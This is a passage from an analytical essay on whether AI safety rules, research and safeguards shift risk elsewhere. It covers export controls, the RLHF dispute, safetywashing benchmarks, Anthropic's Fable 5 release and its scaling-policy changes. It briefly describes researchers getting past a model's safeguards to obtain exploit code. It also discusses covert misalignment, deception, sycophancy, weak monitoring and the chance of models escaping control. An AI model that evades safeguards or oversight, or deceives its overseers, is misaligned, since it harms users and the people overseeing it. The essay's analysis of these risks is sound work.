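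These gaps don't show how much the export controls slowed Chinese developers, because that depends on how far behind they would have been without the controls. The controls account for the whole eight-month gap if the developers would otherwise have drawn level, and for none of it if they would have been eight months behind anyway. The chip shortage may also have led them to use chips more efficiently. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but by May 2026 DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. The shortage could explain this change, but so could ordinary competition.

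Developers often copy a stronger model through *distillation*, which means training their own model on its answers. This lets a follower benefit from the leader's work, as in Gan's model of two countries. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at the hardest hacking tasks. On a test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

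If that explanation is right, American safeguards may have had a spillover benefit. A public model that refuses to write attack software gives a developer copying it few examples to train on, so the copy would be weaker at the most dangerous tasks. This is speculative, and Moonshot may have put its effort into other capabilities. Any benefit would also be temporary, because a developer that wants a model to be good at hacking can train it for that directly.

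### Local rules and developers who stay put

A company sometimes finds it easier to follow the strictest country's rules everywhere than to run a different version for each market. A local safety rule then reduces risk abroad, and people can't avoid it by pretending to be somewhere else.

*X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested access to 154 pornography sites from more than 20 jurisdictions and found only two that checked ages wherever the visitor was. Only one appeared to block VPNs. Age checks drive visitors away, and sites can easily limit the checks to countries that require them.

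Some AI rules are likely to affect users abroad more than others. If a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, it will refuse them wherever people use it, and training a second version for laxer countries costs money. Age checks and filters on a chatbot's answers, however, are as easy to switch off outside the strict country as a website's age check. A regulator worried about displacement therefore has a reason to favor rules about how developers train and test models over rules about who may log in. Developers could still respond by keeping a model out of the strict country, as Pornhub did when it blocked access to its site in many American states.

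In the cases here, users moved rather than developers, although opponents of safety rules often predict that the rules will drive developers abroad. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are Chinese companies, not American laboratories that left to avoid regulation. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019, before most countries had any AI rules. The multinationals in Europe's carbon market showed that companies don't always leave when they can. AI developers might leave if a rule were expensive enough. To show that they had, researchers would need records of where the developers train models, hire staff and launch products before and after the rule, and the same records for similar developers that it didn't cover.

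## Whether safety research and safeguards bring deployment forward

Researchers can use search data to track users who lose access to a chatbot. It is much harder to tell whether a safety improvement led a developer to release a model sooner, because nobody can observe when the developer would otherwise have released it. Trammell's model predicts that developers release sooner when their models become safer, and critics of AI safety research have said for years that this already happens. Their main example is a training method that safety researchers helped to invent.

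### The dispute over RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of a language model's answers they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to early 2021. He expected that people would one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they couldn't easily judge, and saw RLHF as the simple version to get working first. In November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users two months later, by which time Google and Microsoft were racing to compete. Critics concluded that safety researchers had helped make chatbots marketable.

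Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) replies that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it was worth money. Christiano made a "wild" guess that their own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The work also let researchers study how a working method fails instead of speculating about it. Holding the method back might also have led people to underestimate AI for longer, so that progress would have come later but more abruptly.

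Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF training, which counted against the claim that everyone was about to do it anyway.

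Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first seemed. Habryka compared ChatGPT's impact to $10 billion of extra investment in AI, which Christiano called unreasonable. But Habryka was counting total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so the increase was only 2% to 5%, which Christiano could accept. Christiano then estimated that without ChatGPT's launch, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF responsible for at least 4 to 8 of those weeks.

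The remaining disagreement is about what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano thought a chatbot trained on good examples of dialogue would have caused nearly as much excitement, because most of the novelty lay in a free, simple chat window and in progress that the public hadn't noticed. OpenAI had earlier trained one model on highly rated answers and another with RLHF, which allowed a rough comparison. In tests Christiano had seen, the RLHF model was only modestly better. Other commenters pointed out that the two models might also have differed in their training data.

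One commenter suggested that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones, and that companies decide whether to launch largely by how well they can prevent the bad ones, so average quality may be the wrong thing to compare. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose behavior alarmed people in February 2023, seemed to test this. Habryka took it as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product. However, the claim that Microsoft had skipped RLHF was an outsider's guess, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot poorly. If RLHF made the launch possible by preventing embarrassing answers, the wider use that followed was rebound. The exchange makes that plausible, but neither side had evidence that could separate the effect of RLHF from the effects of the chat window and the better underlying model.

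Another critic argued that the safety researchers' work on RLHF had achieved nothing if companies would have developed it anyway, and had done harm otherwise. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters a lot, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That is right, but the benefits and the harm should be judged against the same assumption about what would have happened otherwise. If safety researchers developed RLHF a year before anyone else would have, they deserve both credit for the safety research and blame for the products that came a year earlier as a result.

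Christiano conceded that the research on RLHF might have come too early. Most of the follow-up work didn't work on models the size of GPT-3, and some of it needed models roughly a hundred times larger than he had expected. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked on smaller models.

### Measuring safety and capability together

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika asked researchers to report how much a safety technique improves a model's general capabilities as well as its safety. They wanted safety to improve relative to capabilities, which doesn't happen if a technique advances both equally.

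In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything separate from capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then put the tests on the same scale and calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. It captured about 71% of the variation, so a single number described most of the difference in the models' scores.

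Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this number and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to be less safe. The tests of ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They counted any correlation below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
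|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts; used in research on supervising AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Doesn't repeat common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Holds conversations of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows fewer American stereotypes | 29% |
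| MACHIAVELLI | Does less harm in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user favours | −67% |

A developer could raise its scores on the first four benchmarks by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. A benchmark's subject is a poor predictor of whether this is possible. Scores for knowing what is ethical correlated with capability, but scores for behaving well did not. The choice of formula can also matter. Two standard measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations of 20% and 96% with accuracy on the same questions.

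These results don't show that safety research makes models more capable. Larger models are usually better at both mathematics and avoiding misconceptions, and that would be true even if nobody had ever studied truthfulness. Measuring a spillover from research requires applying a technique to one model and testing its safety and abilities before and after. The models that Ren and colleagues tested are also old by now, and training since 2024 may have changed the correlations, particularly for sycophancy, which developers have worked on directly.

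In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method and trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip. The best methods greatly reduced the faults, left general ability largely intact and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse.

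So at least some safety work does little to improve capabilities directly. But capability scores don't measure the effect Habryka worried about. A model that deceives people less may be much easier to sell to a bank even if it is no better at mathematics. Critics of RLHF mostly objected that it made existing abilities marketable, and measuring that would require evidence about customers and launch decisions. In Trammell's account, safety research keeps its full effect until developers respond to it, and automated fixes that take little effort could shorten that delay.

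### Safeguards as a condition of release

In 2025, two developers released products with safeguards that their policies require for models with dangerous capabilities. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a set of protections against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require these protections, but it could no longer rule this out. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as highly capable in biology. OpenAI called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

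In each case the safeguard and the product arrived together. The dates alone don't show whether the safeguard made the launch possible or the company set a launch date and engineers hurried to finish the safeguard in time.

The evidence about Claude Fable 5 is much better, because Anthropic said in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, that a public release depended on stronger safeguards. In the month before the June launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). At the launch, Anthropic said its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Dianne Penn, its head of product management, called the safeguards "the core of why we have been able to release Fable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases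 ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026).

The government's next actions came close to testing whether safeguards bring deployment forward. On June 12, three days after the launch, it imposed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everybody because it couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an AI system that detects and blocks risky requests, which stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and public access resumed the next day.

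Anthropic said the Amazon technique had revealed nothing unique to Fable 5. It led the model to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tried eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and all eight could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But if it is right, the new classifier reduced danger very little, even though it did a great deal to bring the model back. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A safeguard's effect on risk can therefore differ greatly from its effect on a release, especially when the people who approve the release judge it by a well-publicised failure.

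This is the best available evidence that a safeguard brought a release forward. Whether it also raised total risk depends on what Anthropic would have done without it. Suppose that an unprotected public release would lead to 100 serious incidents a month, that restricted access leads to none, and that the safeguards prevent 95% of incidents. These numbers are invented. Over a year, a protected public release leads to 60 incidents, and the comparison looks like this:

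| Without the safeguards, the developer would have | Incidents without them | Incidents with them | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released the model at once | 1,200 | 60 | 1,140 fewer |
| Restricted it for six months, then released it | 600 | 60 | 540 fewer |
| Restricted it all year | 0 | 60 | 60 more |

The safeguards increase risk only if the developer would otherwise have restricted the model for more than 95% of the year, leaving it unrestricted for less than about 18 days. If they prevented only half of the incidents, the threshold would be six months. A good safeguard can therefore bring a release forward by many months and still reduce risk, provided that the developer would otherwise have released the model without safeguards fairly soon.

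Anthropic might not have kept the model restricted for long. A week after it announced the model, OpenAI began sharing a similar one, GPT-5.4-Cyber, with hundreds of organisations and said thousands more would follow within weeks, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic was also widening access, from about 40 organisations to roughly 190. But these were still selected partners, and neither company had said it would release such a model to the public without safeguards. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of a public release and is little help in judging the risk of a single disastrous attack.

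### Safe because of safeguards, or because of limits

Blocking requests about hacking does nothing to reduce the risk that a model will pursue its own aims. On the day Fable 5 launched, METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, published a quick check of the underlying model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR found the tasks too few and too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. With a little extra information from Anthropic, it judged that the model was still unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and the reassurance came from this judgment about the model's limits.

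The same question came up over Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The report argued that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harmful things unnoticed), that serious hidden misalignment was unlikely, and that Anthropic's protections would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway.

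In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing from it.

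If they are right, it would be a mistake to credit safeguards with all of the low risk. Suppose a model without safeguards has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, because it isn't capable of much, and safeguards lower this to 0.8%. A developer that attributes the whole 99.2% chance of safety to its safeguards will expect them to work just as well on a far more capable model. In Trammell's model, a developer with such false confidence takes much more risk than it intends to.

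Safety that depends on limited capability also weakens as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much fuller access, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

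### Does safety research handicap careful developers?

Some advocates of regulation have a different worry, that safety research could leave the most advanced AI with the least careful developer. They reason that if researchers show that developers need another safeguard, and no law requires it, only the cautious developers will adopt it, and it will slow them down. Their reckless rivals will then pull ahead, attract more investment and use their better models to improve the next ones.

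This can happen even if the safeguard works well. Suppose a cautious developer would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 2% if it led the field, a reckless one with a probability of 10%, and each is equally likely to lead. Total risk is 6%. The cautious developer adopts a safeguard that halves its own risk to 1%, but its chance of leading drops to 40%:

0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.4%

Total risk has gone up. The safeguard reduces total risk only if it lowers the cautious developer's chance of leading by less than about 5.6 percentage points. If both developers adopted it and their chances of leading stayed equal, total risk would fall to 3%. The example assumes that only the leader is dangerous and that the reckless developer is five times as dangerous as the cautious one. With a smaller gap, total risk would rise less when the cautious developer lost the lead.

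The argument is weakest in assuming that all safety research adds to a developer's work. Some research does, by revealing a new problem that a developer who takes it seriously has to address. Other research reduces the effort that existing safety work takes. If a cautious developer spends 20% of its effort on safety and a new method lets it do the same job with 10%, the method helps it keep up with its rivals. The fixes that Chen and colleagues' agents found in half an hour of training on one chip look like the second kind.

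Developers also adopt safety techniques for commercial reasons. RLHF spread through the industry because customers liked the results. Developers therefore tend to adopt techniques that improve the product more evenly, but these techniques are also the most likely to speed up deployment. Techniques that improve only safety avoid that effect, but reckless developers have little reason to use them. It is hard to avoid both problems unless a rule or a customer requires the safeguard.

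So far there is little sign that a leading developer has lost its position by being cautious. Fable 5 launched with unusually restrictive safeguards and was still the best publicly available model overall in tests by the evaluation company Vals AI. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. By the launch, Anthropic had also passed OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up, according to a headline in The Straits Times. One company's success is weak evidence, since Anthropic might have done better with fewer restrictions, and METR's reviewers didn't find the company's precautions especially strong. Its clearest losses came from disputes with the government. The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in 2026 after it refused to allow some military uses of its models, and it lost almost three weeks of Fable 5 sales to the export controls.

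Technical research and regulation depend on each other here. A law could bind every developer and so deal with uneven adoption, which is why advocates who accept the argument usually conclude that money should move from research to lobbying. But a legislature can't sensibly require a safeguard that nobody has invented, or a test that nobody knows how to run. Research on safeguards that an inspector could check at any company is least vulnerable to the argument.

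## Developers' claim that acting alone would not lower total risk

Several leading AI companies reserve the right in their safety frameworks to weaken their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. These frameworks explain how a company will test its models for severe dangers and what protections it will use. The companies reason that one developer's restraint achieves little if a rival will cause the harm anyway, and that it might even make things worse by leaving the field to less careful developers.

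### Anthropic's changing promise

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The only exception involving rivals was for an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its restrictions.

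In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It now applied if a competitor had merely passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic might then lower its own protections, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would also admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, describes the 2023 exception as a precursor of this much broader one.

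Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to add protections while others went ahead without them, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a stronger claim than the 2024 clause required. Weaker safeguards could be justified under that clause if nearly all the harm that stronger ones would prevent was going to happen elsewhere anyway. A pause makes the world less safe only if it causes more harm elsewhere than it prevents at Anthropic.

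In the latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic repeats the argument but concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen", though it thinks the situation is likely enough to prepare for. The case against pausing alone is therefore a forecast, and Anthropic offers no example of a pause that made the world less safe.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the rewrite also changed Anthropic's starting point. Before, Anthropic started from strong future protections and could lower them if rivals did less. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. For example, security good enough to stop a government from stealing its models is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept all the protections it already had.

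### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to version 3.4 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. One way to cross that threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
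| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their protections, and delay as needed to do so |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation Anthropic's argument is about. In that situation, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic also expects to often know too little about competitors to tell which situation it is in. Both promises to delay require good evidence about competitors, so without it Anthropic is free to continue. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic needed grounds for lowering its safeguards, so a lack of evidence was a reason to keep them.

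Version 3.4 does make it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on a comparison with competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The report must include what Anthropic knows about its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its own models pose significant risks, even if they add little to the industry's total, which keeps its account of those risks separate from its estimate of net effects.

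The appendix may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold. Anthropic was still working out the consequences. Whether it has to delay under the appendix depends on how close its competitors are.

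### Other companies' clauses

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, did not compare its safeguards with those of competitors. OpenAI added such a comparison in April 2025, with more conditions than Anthropic's. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

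Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, didn't address whether acting alone would lower total risk. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but said it might lower security for a model that was no more capable than public models with weaker security. It also wrote that certain measures would reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". This is plausible for protection against theft, since a thief may be able to steal an equally good model elsewhere, but it is wrong for a safeguard that stops a chatbot from giving its own users dangerous medical advice.

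Williams and colleagues found such comparisons in at least six of the thirteen frameworks that organisations had published by October 2025. The count includes some indirect cases. Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models. Amazon mentions "existing tools" and gives internet search as its example, so it may not have meant competitors' models.

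Meta's version has a logical flaw. A model reaches its critical threshold only if some catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies release equally dangerous models, the scenario could still occur if either one were missing, so neither reaches the threshold. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker spends time in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two of them is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable.

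### What a company has to verify

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to lower its safeguards on these grounds has to verify three things, and no company's framework explains how it would do so.

The claim assumes that the rival's model has the dangerous capability. Companies find this hard to judge even for their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. They know much less about a competitor's model, and the competitor might exaggerate its abilities in announcements.

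The claim assumes that the rival's safeguards are weaker, which is hard to verify. The rival may keep some of them secret, and testing its model's behaviour won't reveal everything. Two companies can also achieve the same protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can rigorously measure even their own safeguards.

A developer may claim that lowering its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase total risk if a rival's model is already unguarded. Whether that is true depends on the kind of harm. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon may need only one model, so a second unguarded one may add little. But the terrorist may not know that the rival's model can help, or may find it hard to use. Using two models together may also be more dangerous than using either alone, because they have different strengths.

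The claim fails for harms that grow with the number of users, because a company's safeguards protect its own users whatever its rivals do. Suppose two chatbots have 100 million users each. The careful company's chatbot causes one serious incident per million users, and its rival's causes ten, for a total of 1,100. If the careful company lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, the total rises to 2,000.

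The claim is also doubtful for loss of control. If one badly protected model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is about 2%. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might interact and make one another more dangerous.

Under these clauses, one defector can lower standards at many companies. Suppose each of five companies would have 100 serious incidents without safeguards and prevents 95, which leaves 25 in total. One company cuts its safeguards and prevents only 50, so the total rises to 70. If the other four then cut theirs and prevent 55 each, each is still more protective than the defector, but the total rises to 230. Most of the increase comes from the four that responded. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would forbid such a response, provided that OpenAI estimated the effect correctly. Standards can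 also fall without a defector, through a series of small comparisons.

Williams and colleagues accept that a safeguard may be pointless if everyone can get the same help elsewhere, and they don't object to measuring marginal risk in general. But they find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator that it should be allowed to cut safety because a competitor has killed more people.

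### The premises behind not pausing

The argument that Anthropic gives for not promising to pause alone has four premises:

1. Rivals will continue if a careful developer pauses.
2. Those rivals are less careful.
3. They will fill the gap it leaves.
4. The careful developer's presence lowers total risk.

To support the premise that rivals will continue, Anthropic would need evidence of how they respond to a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause as an opportunity. He also expects that Anthropic would look deluded, while its rivals would find it easier to recruit and raise money. His judgement is informed, but he works for Anthropic. A pause might also help even if rivals continue. Gan models two countries, with a follower that never slows down. Adding a 12-month pause to the leader's extra safety research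 cut total risk by a further 28 percentage points if the danger ended when the first country finished, and by about 5 points if it lasted until both had finished.

Outsiders struggle to compare developers' safeguards, so they can't easily tell whether rivals are less careful. The rivals American companies have in mind are often Chinese. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But the US government's tests in 2026 put leading Chinese models six to eight months behind American ones, so a pause of a few weeks would more likely give the lead to another American company. Not all Chinese developers are indifferent to safety. Shanghai AI Lab is one of the thirteen organisations with a published framework, although a framework doesn't prove that a developer is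 careful.

One critic of version 3.0 objected that carefulness isn't a fixed trait. If a careful company goes as fast as it can to keep up with a reckless one, it's unclear why we should still call it careful. It could have better filters and security than the reckless company, but those would help little if the main danger came from speed.

The premise that rivals fill the gap left by a pause requires evidence that the pause causes them to do something they would not otherwise have done. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Claude Mythos back for four months. OpenAI began sharing its similar model a week after Anthropic's announcement, but this timing does not establish displacement, because OpenAI can't have trained the model in a week and would probably have had it whatever Anthropic did. OpenAI also restricted access. If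 it would have done the same without Anthropic's restraint, that restraint removed Anthropic's share of the risk without adding to OpenAI's.

### Whether a careful company improves the others

The fourth premise is the hardest to test, and Anthropic's whole strategy depends on it. Amodei calls this strategy the "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy Anthropic's published safety techniques, and good practices attract talented people, which encourages competitors to adopt the same practices. Amodei asks new employees who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few employees do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

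The best evidence for this kind of spillover benefit is the spread of safety frameworks. After Anthropic published the first one, 11 other companies adopted similar documents. Williams and Freund add that these frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, since Karnofsky had developed the idea with the evaluation group METR and pitched it in 2023. Another company might have gone first. And a framework reduces risk only if it changes what a company does. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's policy did this by getting many teams to make the company's models harder to trick into helping with weapons.

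The exceptions may also have spread from Anthropic to other companies. Anthropic introduced its broad competitor clause in October 2024, and the comparisons at the other five companies appeared between February and April 2025. Those companies may have thought of the idea independently. But if companies copy Anthropic's protections, they can also copy its reasons for relaxing them. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 to weaken their own promises without adopting the new risk reports that came with it.

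A leading company can also speed up the race. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards both superintelligence and better safety, and that even the best safety practices are still woefully inadequate. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field.

Suppose a hypothetical careful company's rivals would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the company didn't exist, and the company adds an independent 2% chance of its own. The company lowers total risk only if it reduces its rivals' risk to below about 8.2%. If competition from the company first raises the rivals' risk to 12%, its good influence has to cut that risk by about a third.

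Even if the company's presence lowers risk, a pause is harmful only if the company loses too much of its influence as a result. Amodei writes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. That makes a short pause easier to justify than leaving the field.

### Was dropping the promise a mistake?

Karnofsky had other reasons for dropping the promise. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive protections or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit it. He also thought that the strongest security standard was currently out of reach, so keeping the promise might have meant pausing for years. In his view, a company that is winning is also more credible when it proposes that everyone slow down. He thinks a pause could be right in some circumstances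 but doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance.

Anthropic announced in November that it had met its research threshold. This is some evidence for the point about incentives, because the admission would have had much more serious consequences for the company under the old policy. But Anthropic made the announcement in a filing for its stock-market launch, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. The duty to warn investors may have done more to prompt the admission than the new policy did.

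Many critics felt misled. One recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Anthropic had called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Critics also argued that a promise the company can rewrite whenever it likes is not a commitment. That objection applies equally to the promises in version 3.4.

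Williams and Freund think that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also point out that a pause would have given governments a credible sign of danger, and that a report admitting high risk while the company carries on will not have the same effect. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They add that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei's essay in November partly did this by proposing legal limits on the pace of AI development.

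### A delay in November 2026

Anthropic slowed down alone on November 30, 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's release and also reports limits on employees' use of it. The difference matters for displacement because a company that delays only the public release may lose customers but can keep using the model to build the next one, while delaying training also gives rivals time to catch up in research.

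Amodei also wants companies to have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop its successor. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, and wants a law to make everyone wait the full period. We would expect this from a company that believes its own argument about collective action.

Version 3.4 doesn't prevent such a delay. Anthropic evidently judged that slowing down alone for six weeks was worthwhile, so its argument can't apply to every case of acting alone. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This suggests that investors didn't expect a short delay to do much damage, although Nolan notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated that weekend.

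Researchers could use the delay to test the first and third premises by recording when rivals start training runs and release models, and whether Anthropic's customers switch to them. They would need to know the rivals' earlier plans, because a December launch may have been planned months before. If a rival delays its own model, that could be a spillover benefit. Johnson interprets the pause as partly an attempt to nudge other companies towards calling for a larger halt.

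### Should careful employees leave?

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged employees who care about safety to leave the frontier companies. The usual objection is that less careful people would replace them. The companies make a similar argument that if one developer stopped, less careful developers would take its place.

An employee's departure affects risk differently depending on the replacement. Suppose a safety researcher prevents 10 units of harm a year at a company, and the replacement would prevent 7. Leaving then adds 3 units of harm a year, and total risk falls if the researcher can prevent more than 3 elsewhere, for example at an evaluation group or a regulator. If the company leaves the post empty, the researcher has to prevent more than 10 elsewhere. When the departing employee makes models more capable, a less able replacement may reduce risk by slowing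 the company down, but a less careful one may increase it.

These figures apply to one person who leaves quietly. If a hundred safety researchers left together, the company might run out of good replacements, which would increase the loss per person, and it would be under much more pressure to change. As in Redwood Research's model, valuable employees can win concessions by threatening to quit. Employees who leave can't make the threat again, but the company has little reason to take it seriously if nobody ever leaves.

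Amodei's account of recruitment gives some support to Bengio. If companies change their practices when a few candidates explain why they turned down a job, they should also notice when employees explain why they quit. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its competitors a false impression of how much recruits care. Quitting a well-paid job is more convincing evidence that someone cares about a company's practices.

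Anthropic's recent history is inconclusive. Several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the months before the November delay. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced the delay and said it was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to work such as alignment and security. Amodei called the decision proactive, and the company had moved dozens of others in the preceding months. The departures may have added to the pressure, but so may the employees who stayed and argued for the same changes.

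## How comparisons with existing models shape open-weight releases

To judge whether a competitor's safeguards are weaker than its own, a company has to guess at much of what the competitor does. Open-weight models are easier to compare because anyone can download and test them. Some developers have used such comparisons to justify publishing their own weights, which they can't take back if the comparison turns out to be wrong.

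### The marginal-risk method

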